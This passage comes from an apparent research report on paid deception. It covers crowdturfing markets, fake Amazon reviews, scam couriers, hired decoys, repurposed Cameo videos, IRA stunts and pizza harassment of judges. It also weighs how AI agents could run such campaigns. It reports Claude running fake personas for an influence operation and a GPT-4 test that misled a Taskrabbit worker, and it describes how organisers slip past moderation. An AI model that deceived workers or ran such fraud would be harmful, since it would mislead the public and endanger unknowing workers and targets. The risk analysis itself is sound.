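Wang's study contains no such figure for crowdsourcing sites in general. The most likely source is a pair of numbers that the press misreported. MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Industry Dupes Social Media Users* (2011) described Zhubajie and Sandaha as "88 and 92 percent crowdturfing", and Discover's *Scamming Social Media with Crowdsourcing is a Million-Dollar Business* repeated it. In the study, the five most common types of campaign made up 88 percent of the crowdturfing campaigns on Zhubajie and 91 percent on Sandaha. The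 study could not have measured crowdturfing's share of all work on Zhubajie, because the researchers crawled only that site's crowdturfing section. On Sandaha the share was 100 percent, since the site sold nothing else.

The figure could also come from the study's survey of American sites, where crowdturfing made up 70 to 95 percent of campaigns on four small marketplaces. But the share was 12 percent on Mechanical Turk, which listed more campaigns in one month than the largest of the four did in a year. Wang and colleagues classified the campaigns by keyword. They read the ones that the keywords had not flagged and confirmed that they were harmless, but they do not describe checking the flagged ones, so the shares may be too high.

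A later study, *A black market for upvotes and likes* (Héder, 2018), did measure a share close to 90 percent. Héder recorded every public campaign he could find on the microtask site Microworkers for a year from February 2016. Of the 1.86 million tasks on offer, 89.7 percent were for online promotion. This is a share of tasks, so a few huge campaigns weigh heavily. A single recruitment test with 99,999 places, which paid nothing, made up 5 percent of the total. The figure covers only Microworkers and should not be applied to other sites.

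### Freelancer.com, 2004 to 2011

The share was lower on sites for larger jobs. For *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues downloaded 842,199 jobs from seven years through the API of Freelancer.com, where workers bid for projects. They read a random sample of 2,000 and judged 29.2 percent abusive, though later papers give the figure as 31 percent.

The definition of abuse was broad. A third of the abusive jobs were for articles meant to raise a page's search ranking, which many firms would call marketing. Without those, the abusive share of jobs falls to about a fifth. Only one of the 2,000 jobs was for fake reviews or astroturfing. Customers on Freelancer mostly bought materials for a campaign, such as accounts, followers, links and text, and could then run it themselves.

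Most of the materials were cheap. A thousand solved CAPTCHAs cost about $1, a thousand Facebook "friends" $26, an article $2 to $4, and a plain Hotmail account less than a cent. Accounts that required a working phone number were more expensive. The classified advertising site Craigslist introduced that requirement for some sections in 2008, and workers bid $3 to $6 per account when the researchers asked for phone-verified ones.

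Motoyama and colleagues posted 15 jobs to test the market and received 228 bids. The site, Freelancer, cancelled one of the jobs, which was for posting on Craigslist. The researchers also hired workers and found that the site's ratings poorly predicted what they would receive. One worker with a score of 9.6 out of 10 filled an order for 5,000 email accounts by repeating the same 508. Ten others each took an order for 1,000 social media followers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Nearly all delivered about the right number, but only one seems to have supplied real people, and in some cases half of one worker's accounts also appeared in another's order. Writers were more reliable, and the researchers paid one to reword the paper's conclusion and printed the result.

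An AI agent that chose workers by rating would have bought the same fakes. It might also have had trouble telling who was doing the work, because suppliers subcontracted. One active Freelancer worker paid others $10 to $20 per thousand email accounts and sold accounts on a separate website for $20 per hundred.

### Microtask sites in 2020

In *Bad Job* (2021), Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino of the US Federal Trade Commission followed three small microtask sites for a month starting in February 2020. They recorded 2,609 campaigns and sorted them by the work requested, checking every category by hand.

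| Type of campaign | Campaigns | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing search results | 1,526 | $0.19 |
| Social media activity | 1,300 | $0.16 |
| Handing over personal information | 422 | $0.44 |
| Reviews and ratings | 231 | $0.46 |
| Marking email as "not spam" | 65 | $0.26 |
| Creating accounts for the customer | 50 | $0.80 |

A campaign could fall into several categories, and the study gives no overall share of abusive work. Since 77 percent of the social media campaigns also aimed at search results, these two largest groups together cover roughly 1,825 campaigns, or 70 percent of the total. Some of these may not have been deceptive, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to pay strangers to search for a phrase and click on a particular result. The review campaigns were more ambiguous. Most asked for honest opinions or used neutral wording, but only six of the 183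 that called for a written review told workers to disclose the payment.

A social media task paid $0.16 on average, little changed from the $0.18 paid for a microblog task on Zhubajie nine years earlier, in 2011. The work was also highly concentrated. One customer was responsible for 1,033 campaigns, many of them promoting a service for writing cheques online, so a marketplace that wanted to reduce abusive work could have started by reviewing that customer's account.

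### Paid product reviews

The best evidence that manipulation works comes from a study of Amazon, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020). The researchers sent assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. Earlier studies generally had to infer from the reviews themselves which ones were fake. These researchers saw the sellers' requests, so they knew which products sellers were buying reviews for and roughly when.

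In these groups, a reviewer buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15 percent of the products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. The researchers tracked about 1,500 products and compared them with competitors. When sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled. For products whose sales the researchers could estimate, average sales rose from around 16 to 20 units a week.

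Some of those extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases. He and colleagues used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect on other shoppers, and found that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales. The gain in ratings began to fade after about two weeks. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that most sellers who bought reviews had poor products, and that shoppers had been misled.

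The organisers in this trade work much as Wang's study described. Oak and Shafiq (2021) surveyed 38 organisers and 36 reviewers in *The Fault in the Stars*. Organisers find the reviewers, tell them how to order, pass screenshots and order numbers to the seller, and report back about refunds. Some shared spreadsheets of products that linked to training slides and to leaderboards with bonuses for the most reviews. An AI agent could do nearly all of this, since it consists of short messages and record-keeping. Amazon's countermeasures would not have slowed it much, because the company delisted only one or two of the roughly 1,600 products in the study (0.1 percent).

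### What happens when a marketplace expels the work

Mechanical Turk tried to keep spam out. Spam made up 41 percent of its tasks in 2010, according to an earlier count, and Wang and colleagues found 12 percent a year later. They say the work moved to smaller sites. It may have, but they measured those sites only once, so their data cannot show whether abuse there rose as it fell on Mechanical Turk.

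Wang and colleagues also found 14 private crowdturfing groups on QQ, with about 2,000 members in total and each group averaging 28 messages a day, mostly idle chat. They conclude that private groups attract far fewer workers than open websites. Workers first have to find a group, and nobody there has a rating or any guarantee of payment. This is encouraging for a marketplace considering expelling such work, but in 2011 Zhubajie was hosting the trade openly, so few workers had a reason to look for a private group.

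When a site bans paid reviews, the trade can move elsewhere. Amazon bans them, so sellers recruit reviewers in Facebook groups. The groups that He and colleagues followed in 2020 had about 16,000 members each on average, eight times as many as all 14 QQ groups together, and each carried 568 requests a day. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but the trade soon reappeared in others. The Hustle's *5-star phonies* describes sellers moving into private groups after an earlier Amazon crackdown, and its reporter found more than 150 such groups in two weeks.

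These groups also operate without escrow. The seller pays nothing until the review is posted, and a reviewer who never gets the refund still has the product. This arrangement works less well for likes or follows, where a cheated worker gets nothing.

Scrutiny has also made the trade harder to observe. Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *Characterizing and Detecting Malicious Crowdsourcing* (2013) that, within a year of the first study of Zhubajie and Sandaha, several crowdturfing sites had begun to show the details of some jobs only to workers who had accepted them. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) reports that at least five sellers of app reviews post their requests in invitation-only Slack or Telegram channels. Even Microworkers has invitation-only campaigns, which Héder could not see or count.

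Without the open marketplace, an AI agent would lose the API, the escrow and the ratings, but it could still join a chat group and send messages, as human organisers do. Expulsion would therefore probably stop an agent that takes the first quick way it finds to get its owner's product noticed. It would be a much smaller obstacle to an agent that somebody has set up to run review fraud and has already introduced to the right groups.

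### Hired supporters at public meetings

Some customers pay people to show support in person. Crowds on Demand, a publicity firm that Adam Swart founded in California in 2012, became known for supplying fake fans and paparazzi, then added rallies and protests. Its best-known case is in New Orleans, where the energy company Entergy wanted to build a gas-fired power plant. Paid actors posed as supporters and spoke in favour of the plant before the city council. The council approved the plant in March 2018, and the use of paid actors became public in May.

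In 2015, a man introduced himself as "a concerned citizen" at a council meeting in Camarillo, California, and spoke against a development. He later told reporters that his part "was scripted, they told me what to say".

These performers knew they were pretending, but the council members did not, and the council had no equivalent of the account histories and click patterns that a website can examine. Seven thousand bought likes hardly matter to a celebrity, as Héder observes, but a handful of speakers can change the impression that a public hearing gives.

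Swart keeps his clients' names secret. He said the firm had worked with dozens of campaigns by 2016, but public records showed payments from only one. The known cases may therefore be a small share of the total.

An agent could hire the same people through a gig marketplace, without the firm. But a convincing speaker for a hearing is harder to find through a listing than someone to hold a sign, and the speaker must also keep quiet afterwards. The Camarillo performer talked even though a professional firm had organised the job. An agent that hired a stranger for one evening would have less power to keep that person quiet.

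### AI-run accounts and paid workers

Writing is the most obvious part of this trade for AI to take over. Freelancer's customers paid $2 to $4 for an article, and a language model now produces one for a tiny fraction of that. AI can also run the accounts that post the text. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial influence operation that had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and chose whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. None of the content went viral, but the operation didn't need a crowd of paid workers to post it.

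Evidence of agents directing paid workers is weaker. Mehta and Deshkumar counted five social media jobs on RentAHuman, but it is unclear whether an agent chose any of them. The median price for those jobs was $1, about six times what Yeung and colleagues found for social media work in 2020. A person or agent organising a large campaign would probably have paid less on an ordinary microtask site.

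This evidence suggests that AI is replacing paid commenters rather than hiring them. It has made less difference to jobs that require something a model lacks, such as a phone number for a new account or a real customer's purchase history. An agent running a campaign would still have reason to pay people for those.

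## Physical and public tasks done by people who did not know their purpose

People who wrote paid reviews or spoke in support of a power plant knew they were faking something. Other organisers have hidden the purpose of a job from the workers as well as the public. These jobs have ranged from holding up a sign to collecting a parcel, and one of them led to the worker being killed.

### A parcel pickup in Ohio

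On the morning of 25 March 2024, William Brock, an 81-year-old man in South Charleston, Ohio, spent a couple of hours on the phone with a caller who said that Brock's nephew was in jail and needed $12,000 for bail, and who then began making threats. While Brock was still on the phone, Lo-Letha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, received a request through the app to collect a package from his house, according to ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio*. Hall was unarmed and asked only about the package. Brock pulled a gun, demanded to know who was behind the calls, took Hall's phone and shot her as she tried to leave. A jury convicted him of murder in January 2026, according to Associated Press' *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver* (2026).

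The scammers wanted the cash without going to the door themselves. They told Hall that somebody wanted a package moved from that address, which was true but incomplete. Brock knew more about Hall's part in the plot than she did. Law&Crime's *Man tricked by scammers into fatally shooting defenseless Uber driver* reports that the callers had threatened to kill Brock's family unless he gave the money to a woman matching Hall's description. The callers could presumably describe her because the app shows customers who is coming.

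Hall might have survived if she had known and believed what Brock knew about the threats, or if he had known and believed, as she did, that the job was an ordinary Uber order. She had driven for Uber for more than a decade, and it is hard to see what she could have noticed before reaching the house.

Police discovered the plot because Brock called 911 after the shooting and a camera in Hall's car had recorded the encounter. A detective in Brock's house then spoke by phone to one of the scammers, who promised to be there in 20 minutes but never came. Uber helped investigators look into the account used to place the order, but they still had not identified the scammers when a judge sentenced Brock to 21 years to life.

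### Other couriers in the same scam

Scammers had been sending drivers for years before this case, although a psychologist who studies fraud told ABC News that it was unusual because scammers generally prefer payments that keep them at a distance. In April 2021, the sheriff of Volusia County, Florida, warned about an Uber driver who had carried $17,500 of a 78-year-old woman's money to the man who ordered the trip, according to WINK News' *Updated grandparents scam involves Uber drivers* (2021). The driver cooperated and faced no charges. That fits the legal doctrine of innocent agency, which treats a person who uses an unknowing worker to commit a crime as having committed it.

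Two years later, police in another Florida city received several such cases within a week. The callers told victims to disguise the money in its packaging so that the driver would not recognize it, according to the City of Cape Coral's *Fraud Alert* (2023). Even a driver who looked closely at the parcel might not have known what it contained.

Some workers noticed something odd but finished the job anyway. James Elmore, a Lyft driver, went to collect a package from an elderly couple near Miami, and they asked him to come inside and speak to a man on the phone. Elmore thought the call was strange but still delivered the package to a shop car park, NBC Chicago reported. The couple lost almost $20,000, according to NBC Miami's *South Florida rideshare driver tricked into delivering stolen money in ‘grandparent scam’*. The Taskrabbit worker in the 2023 GPT-4 test also had doubts but completed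 the task.

A driver interviewed by the radio station KDHL was more suspicious of requests to deliver legal documents. The driver reasoned that nobody would pay $300 to $400 for that when they could send an email, and said the customer would not use the app's calling feature. In June 2026, a retired police officer driving for Uber in Sedona, Arizona, stopped a scam aimed at a woman in her 90s (Martinez, 2026, *Sedona elder fraud thwarted by retired cop turned Uber driver*), but few couriers have police training.

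Police in Parma, Ohio, have followed Uber drivers sent to collect cash from scam victims. When relatives report the scam, officers meet the driver at the house, explain the scam and follow the car to the drop-off, where they have made arrests, according to Hoodline's *Parma cops sound alarm on Uber cash grab scam hitting doorsteps* (2026). Using a driver keeps the organiser away from the victim, but somebody still has to collect the cash at the drop-off. This tactic would not work against an organiser who only wanted a photograph or a public stunt, because nobody has to turn up to receive those.

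### Decoys outside a bank

In September 2008, Anthony Curcio robbed an armoured car outside a Bank of America branch in Monroe, Washington. A week earlier, he had advertised on Craigslist for landscapers, who were to come to the bank on the day of the robbery in reflective vests and blue T-shirts. Curcio wore the same outfit, according to HeraldNet's *Counterfeit Pokémon cards, a $2M scheme and a getaway by inner tube*. He pepper-sprayed a guard, took two bags of money and escaped along a creek, leaving behind a group of men dressed like him.

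The applicants thought they were turning up for outdoor work, so a request to wear a reflective vest would not have seemed odd. Curcio needed them only to be there, dressed as he had asked. Whoever scheduled the armoured car would have recognised the time and place, but had no reason to read advertisements for landscapers.

The decoys may have helped Curcio get away, but they did not keep him from being caught. Kushner's *The All-American Bank Heist* describes Curcio chatting with a receptionist next door to the police station while a helicopter searched overhead. HeraldNet's *Man earns six-year sentence for armored car robbery* (2010) says that in nearly a year of preparation and practice runs, Curcio had failed to plan for an observant witness, among other things. The advertisement was also a risk, because after the robbery every decoy was a potential witness who could show it to the police.

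### A sign on Fiverr and greetings on Cameo

In January 2017, Felix Kjellberg, who ran YouTube's biggest channel, PewDiePie, paid two Indian performers to hold up a sign calling for the death of all Jews. The pair worked on the freelance marketplace Fiverr as Funny Guys and would write any message and dance with it for $5, according to The Daily Dot's *PewDiePie walks back his anti-Semitic prank amid fallout* (2017). Kjellberg said he wanted to show how far people would go to cause an online sensation, according to Ynetnews' *YouTuber dropped for broadcasting anti-Semitic video via Israeli online service*.

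The harm was in the message itself, which the order stated openly. Winsor, a reporter for the Australian broadcaster SBS, wrote that the performers apologised and said they had not known what the message meant. Nobody can check that, but they spoke Tamil and made their living from messages that strangers sent them.

The job came to light because Kjellberg published the video. Fiverr suspended the performers within days and later reinstated them. Disney did not cut its ties with Kjellberg until about a month after the video, following a Wall Street Journal report, according to Fortune (2017).

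In 2023, somebody asked several celebrities to record video messages urging a man called "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. The videos then circulated on social media, with added emojis, links and sometimes the logos of news outlets, to support a false Russian claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was an addict. Microsoft's *Russian influence and cyber operations adapt for long haul* (2023) counted seven such videos from late July onwards, and says the requests probably came through Cameo, where people pay well-known performers for personal video messages, or similar services.

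One of the actors, Elijah Wood, charged at least $340 for a message. Wood's representative confirmed that he had recorded the video on Cameo in response to a request, and said he had not intended it for Zelensky, according to Boing Boing's *Russia is repurposing purchased Cameo videos from US celebrities* (2023). An actor had little reason to doubt a request to encourage someone with an addiction, and might have felt unkind refusing it.

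The propagandists added the harmful part after delivery, so a reviewer could have approved both the order and the finished recording in good faith. Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* reports that the propagandists also edited some of the videos to advertise a fake documentary about the Olympics, as if the celebrities were endorsing it. Microsoft's analysts made the connection because they were tracking Russian propaganda, where the videos ended up.

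### Stunts for the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media. It wanted to deepen political conflict in the United States and, by 2016, to help Donald Trump's presidential campaign and damage Hillary Clinton's. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, alleges that IRA staff also posed as local activists and paid real Americans to perform in public.

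For a set of Florida rallies in August 2016, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. The performer received more than $1,000 for appearing in costume in Florida and New York, according to the special counsel's report for the US Department of Justice. The IRA found most of its recruits by messaging people on social media, but also placed a Craigslist advertisement in connection with a stunt in which someone walked around New York dressed as Santa Claus and wearing a Trump mask.

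These recruits understood the stunt and its political message. They did not know who was paying, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. KCUR (2018), a public radio station, observed that the caged Clinton hardly stood out at a time when Trump's crowds were chanting "lock her up".

The one clue was that the supposed activists had money for costumes and travel but never came to their own events. They usually told the local coordinator that they were busy or elsewhere in the country. An AI agent posing as a person would need similar excuses, which would probably work because real organisers miss events too.

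In May 2016, the IRA also got someone to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing a happy 55th birthday to a "Dear Boss". The organisers explained that the sign was for their leader and funder. Three days later Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose companies funded the IRA, turned 55. The wording accurately described the customer, but only a reader who already suspected Prigozhin could have used it to identify him.

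The pattern across jobs revealed much more than any single job. On 12 November 2016, the IRA staged one rally in New York in support of Trump and another against him. Its staff kept a list of more than 100 Americans, with their political views and what they had been asked to do, but no recruit could see it. The social media companies could compare accounts, but Facebook did not publicly report the Russian spending until September 2017, more than a year after the Florida rallies. Checking names might not have been enough, because the IRA had opened PayPal accounts with the stolen details of real Americans.

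### Premise and its military customers

Premise, a San Francisco company, pays people around the world to answer surveys and photograph things such as shop shelves and cash machines. It has also worked for the US military. *App taps unwitting users abroad*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Tau, 2021), reports that users do not learn which customer ordered a task, although Premise states in its privacy policy that some customers may be governments.

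In 2019 Premise prepared a pitch for American special forces in Afghanistan, offering to map mosques, banks and internet cafés, and to monitor phone and Wi-Fi signals covertly across 100 square kilometres. According to the pitch, the tasks would have to "safeguard true intent". Another Premise document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops, which would get users to move around while the app gathered data in the background. Such a task accurately describes what the worker should do, but the customer may not care how many bus stops there are, so reading the instructions more carefully would not reveal the purpose.

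Premise told Tau that the pitch showed only potential capabilities and did not accurately describe its military work. It also denied that gathering such openly available data was intelligence work. Federal records showed at least $5 million in military projects since 2017, but not how much of that work used disguised tasks.

The location sometimes made users wary of tasks that sounded routine. Premise tasks in Afghanistan typically paid about 25 cents. One user there declined to photograph Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked repeatedly. He thought the tasks could involve spying. Premise replied that it asks for exterior photographs of religious buildings worldwide.

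A task's location can also make it look more suspicious than it is. In Ukraine in 2019, armed soldiers chased off a Premise user who had gone to photograph a field next to a military checkpoint. Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, which reproduces part of a second Journal report, says the Pentagon-funded project was meant to test whether software could tell barley from wheat in satellite images. Premise deleted the task when it learned about the checkpoint.

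The app caused greater alarm after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A leader in Ukraine's military claimed that Russia was using it to collect data about targets, and Premise suspended its work in the country, NBC Bay Area reported. The company denied any link to Russia. Premise (2022) said that its own staff write and vet every task, that every outside customer has a contract, and that it had traced each task in Ukraine to a known customer or its own data gathering. Many of the tasks collected information for humanitarian groups about closed roads, clinics and food supplies. Premise had an interest in defending itself, but it gave a far more detailed account than its accusers, who by its description relied on screenshots of tasks.

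Premise says it knows who ordered every task, a claim most marketplaces cannot make, but the people taking the photographs did not know who had ordered them. Verifying the customer's identity would have made no difference to these workers unless Premise had told them the result.

Employers hid the purpose of fieldwork before apps were used to commission it. *What happens when a cutout is cut out* (Poulson, 2025) quotes a leaked plan for a 2009 study in Yemen by other contractors. Under the plan, local researchers would hear a cover story and not learn who was sponsoring them.

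### Where the organisers divided the work

Of these plans, the Premise pitch comes closest to splitting a task among many workers. The other organisers mostly divided the work once and kept the incriminating part for themselves. The scammers in Ohio made the threats and ordered only a pickup. Curcio attacked the guard, and the propagandists edited the videos. At the Florida rally, the customer relied on a fake identity to deceive the cage builder and the costumed performer. Dividing the props between them hid very little, because each could see the finished stunt.

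| Case | What the worker did not know | Did the text give it away? | Did the place or time? | Did the pattern across tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio pickup | A caller was threatening the man at the door | No | Only to someone who knew about the call | Unknown |
| Monroe decoys | A robbery was about to happen | No | Only to someone who knew the armoured car's schedule | No, there was one advertisement |
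| Fiverr sign | What the words meant, by the workers' account | Yes | No | No need for one |
| Cameo greetings | The video would be aimed at Zelensky | No | No | Probably, if one company saw all the requests |
| IRA stunts | A Russian organisation was paying | No | No | Yes, across accounts and rallies |
| Premise pitch | Who wanted the data, and why | No | Sometimes | Possibly |

Reading the text would have stopped only the Fiverr job, because the customer hid nothing. The place and time would have been informative mainly to outsiders with some private knowledge, such as a bank's delivery schedule. The pattern column looks more promising, but it benefits from hindsight. Seven pleas to a Vladimir with a drug problem look very suspicious now, but Cameo's staff would have seen a handful of greetings among many, perhaps from separate accounts, and encouraging someone to get treatment is normally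 kind.

The divisions also limit what an AI agent could take over. An agent could make the phone calls in the Ohio scam or edit the Cameo videos, and then hire unknowing people for the rest. But it could not pepper-spray a guard, so a plan like Curcio's would still need at least one person who knew they were committing a crime, and that person could refuse, tell someone or get caught.

### Cases that never reached the record

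These cases are a poor sample of paid deception. They became public because somebody died, because celebrities or a presidential election were involved, or because the customer posted the result online, so jobs that nobody noticed are missing. If the IRA had hidden its role better, the woman in the Clinton costume might still believe she was working for local activists.

Refusals also rarely appear in the record, because most people who decline a strange job just scroll past it. Premise claimed more than 100 million completed tasks and surveys by 2021, and Tau describes one man who turned some down. Even a scam that a driver interrupts may never enter official figures. The Star's *US Lyft driver caught up in ‘grandparent scam’ saved grandfather* (2024) reports one such case, but the North Carolina attorney general's office told reporters that it knew of no complaints in the state involving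 rideshare drivers.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often workers recognize a harmful job, because the estimate would be too low if we counted only the completed jobs and too high if we counted only the rescues reported on local news.

The same gap makes it hard to judge the marketplaces. In the published accounts of the six main cases, no marketplace discovered the plan before the worker did the job. But a company that quietly cancels a suspicious order has little reason to announce it. The public learned that Freelancer had cancelled a test job only because the customers were researchers.

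## Harassment carried out through deliveries, visits and hired strangers

In most of the cases so far, the person sent to an address was there to collect money, gather information or draw attention. A harasser may only want to make the target answer the door to a stranger.

The simplest way to harass someone through strangers is to order something to their home, either in their name or in a name chosen to frighten them, and let an ordinary courier deliver it. A harasser can also draw visitors there by posting a false advertisement in the target's name that offers sex or free goods and gives the address. Harassers can pay for posts and reviews too, since a microtask worker who will praise a restaurant for less than a dollar can just as easily accuse a dentist of malpractice. In each case the delivery company or website works normally, and the couriers and visitors usually don't know they are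 taking part in harassment.

### Pizzas sent to judges

In February 2025, a pizza that nobody in the household had ordered arrived at the home of J. Michelle Childs, a federal appeals judge in Washington who had recently ruled against the Trump administration in a case about the firing of a government watchdog. Hawkins reported in *Fake pizza orders sent to judges seen as threat to judicial safety* that six more pizzas came over the next few months, some of them just after Childs had spoken publicly about threats to judges. She and her husband now question couriers through a doorbell camera and keep the door shut.

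Judges understood the pizzas to mean that the sender knew where they lived. Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, told Hawkins that the senders escalated, sending pizzas first to judges, then to judges' children, and then to both in the name of her son, Daniel Anderl. A lawyer posing as a deliveryman had shot Anderl dead at the family's home in 2020, when he was 20. Pizzas in Anderl's name went to Robert Lasnik, a judge in Washington state, and to two of his adult children, who live in different cities. They arrived after a television station picked up an article in which Lasnik criticised attacks on judges, according to *Judges who rule against Trump are getting ‘pizza doxings’* (Riccardi, 2025).

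The Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, has not published a count of the deliveries. In May 2025 it told Salas of 103, including 20 in her son's name, and it later told her there had been more. Those figures come from NBC News Clone's *Judges who ruled against Trump*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report. Riccardi gives a similar total of more than 100 since 2024, most of them in 2025. Some judges told Hawkins there might have been hundreds, and IBTimes UK reports that more than 50 judges were affected. Several of these figures originally came from Salas, so they don't independently confirm one another. The Marshals' total also leaves out state judges, some of whom received pizzas too.

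By May 2025, orders in Anderl's name had reached Washington, D.C., and at least seven states, from Rhode Island to Oregon. The campaign as a whole reached more places. Stephen Bough, a judge in Kansas City, received pizzas at one and two in the morning, and his daughter received one 800 miles away in Atlanta.

The official response has produced few public results. In March 2025 the Marshals' New York office warned judges about anonymous Domino's deliveries and said several districts had seen them, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Judges fear for their safety amid a wave of threats* (2025). Senator Dick Durbin then asked the Justice Department and the FBI how many deliveries there had been, whether the senders were coordinating and whether data brokers had supplied the addresses, in a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). In March 2026 the director of the Marshals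 Service told The Washington Times (2026) that the investigation was still open and that the FBI and CIA had helped. Salas complained that neither the attorney general nor the deputy attorney general had stood at a podium and promised to prosecute those responsible.

Two judges said the Marshals suspected foreign involvement. A security contractor who works for the courts found signs of it in online forums sympathetic to Russia, but said his company had not investigated enough to link the deliveries to Russia. He thought the first wave might have begun without foreign help. If he is right, the deliveries may have had no single organiser.

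Investigators had much more success with a smaller case in Florida. In March 2026, someone placed two large pizza orders for the homes of two state judges in the Tampa area, one for $381.70 and the other, a day later, for $252.88. Both orders were cancelled before delivery. One of the judges had a hearing on a temporary injunction scheduled for the day of the first order. Investigators used subpoenas to trace the orders to an internet connection at the home of Jonathan Miller, according to Hoodline's *Pizza Prank From Hell Nets Plant City Man Nearly 2 Years* (2026), a local summary written with AI assistance. Prosecutors charged Miller with fraudulent use of personal information because the orders used the judges' names and contact details. He admitted placing the orders and received a sentence of nearly two years.

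### Herrick v. Grindr

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up profiles in Herrick's name on Grindr, a dating app that shows users who is nearby. Posing as Herrick, he chatted with other users and directed them to Herrick's home and workplace. MediaPost reported that more than 1,100 men turned up over five months, according to Herrick's lawsuit.

The profiles described Herrick to these men as having drugs to share and wanting to role-play rape, according to *Matthew Herrick v Grindr LLC* (2019), an account by his lawyers at C.A. Goldberg, PLLC. This made the visits more dangerous than an unwanted food delivery, because a man who believed the profile could have taken Herrick's refusal as part of the role-play.

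Herrick went to the police 14 times and asked Grindr for help about 50 times, according to his lawsuit. His lawyers later put the number of reports to Grindr at more than 100. He obtained an order of protection against his ex-boyfriend, but the visits continued. In January 2017 he sued Grindr in a New York state court, which ordered the company the same day to disable every account impersonating him. His lawyers say Grindr replied that it lacked the technology to keep the ex-boyfriend out. The company moved the case to federal court, where the judge refused to extend the state court's order and, a year later, dismissed the case.

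The appeals court upheld the dismissal in the Second Circuit's *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). Most of the ruling turns on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. The shield applies if three conditions are met:

1. The defendant provides an interactive computer service. Herrick had already conceded this.
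2. The claim is based on information that somebody else provided. Herrick argued that he was suing over how Grindr managed its users, and that the app's location feature was Grindr's own content. The judges disagreed. The harm came from the ex-boyfriend's profiles and messages, and since Herrick no longer used the app, any location data must have come from the ex-boyfriend too.
3. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher of that information. Herrick argued that Grindr was a defective product because it lacked safety features. The judges answered that those features mattered only because they would have made the false profiles harder to post or easier to remove, and that deciding what to post or remove is a publisher's job.

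The court also described the matching and location features as "neutral assistance" because they were equally available to honest users and people who meant harm.

Herrick's claims that Grindr had misled him failed for other reasons. Grindr's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for monitoring what users posted. Herrick had also closed his account in 2015, more than a year before the harassment began, so he would have suffered just as much if he had never joined or read Grindr's promises. This causation argument is hard to dispute, but it leaves the target of such a campaign in a weak position. Childs was not the customer, so she could not have relied on a pizza company's promises to its customers either.

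In *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit*, law professor Goldman (2019) agreed completely with the court's treatment of Herrick's claim that Grindr should have warned him, but expected Herrick's lawyers to argue that this treatment conflicted with another appeals court's decision. One of those lawyers, Tor Ekeland, told Courthouse News that Congress needed to step in because the courts were failing to protect the public. In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), the Supreme Court refused in one line to hear the case.

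The ruling is a summary order, so it does not bind later courts. The case ended before trial, and no court tested the number of visitors or complaints. The judges' reasoning would be the same for ten visitors as for 1,100.

### False advertisements, and harassment as a job

The same method predates dating apps. In *United States v. Sayer* (2014), another federal appeals court upheld Shawn Sayer's five-year prison sentence for cyberstalking a former girlfriend. In 2008, strange men began arriving at her house in Maine expecting sex. They had seen Craigslist advertisements that she had not placed, with photographs of her and directions to the house. She changed her name and moved to Louisiana in June 2009, but Sayer found her, and that August a stranger came to her new home as well.

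A moderator would have had little reason to remove one of those advertisements, because it looked like others in the same section and only the woman in the photographs could have said that she hadn't written it.

Harassment can also be paid work. In August 2019, members of eBay's security staff harassed Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter had criticised the company. According to the US Department of Justice, they sent threatening messages on Twitter and had live cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a book on surviving the death of a spouse delivered to the couple's home. They also used Craigslist to invite strangers to the house for sex. Seven people pleaded guilty, and in 2024 eBay agreed to pay a $3 million criminal penalty.

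The florist received only an order for a wreath, and the bookseller only an order for a book about grief. Both are common sympathy gifts. The plan failed after some of the staff travelled to Massachusetts to watch the couple, who noticed them and told the police.

### Who could have noticed

These campaigns are hard to moderate because almost nothing in an order shows that it is harmful. People send food to friends, parents and offices, so a delivery address that differs from the customer's own is weak evidence of harassment. The Florida prosecution shows that using somebody else's details can be a crime, but a pizza shop can't tell from the order whether the person named on it agreed. A hundred or so deliveries spread over more than a year would also go unnoticed among a national chain's ordinary sales.

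Much of the harm comes from repetition. After Carroll Kelly, a state judge in Florida, ruled in a cyberstalking case, the losing party warned her that something would happen to her. Within hours she had 10,000 new emails, and by the next morning ten times as many, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Court Judges Face Threats as Congress Weighs Security Bill* (2025). The emails temporarily stopped her work, though any one of them alone would have been a nuisance at most.

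The target has some of the best evidence that a delivery is harassment. Childs knew that she had ordered nothing and had just made a controversial ruling. Bough knew that the woman in Atlanta who got a pizza was his daughter. Judges also recognised Anderl's name, which would have meant nothing to most people taking the order. A company could have blocked the name once somebody explained it, but the senders could have gone back to other names.

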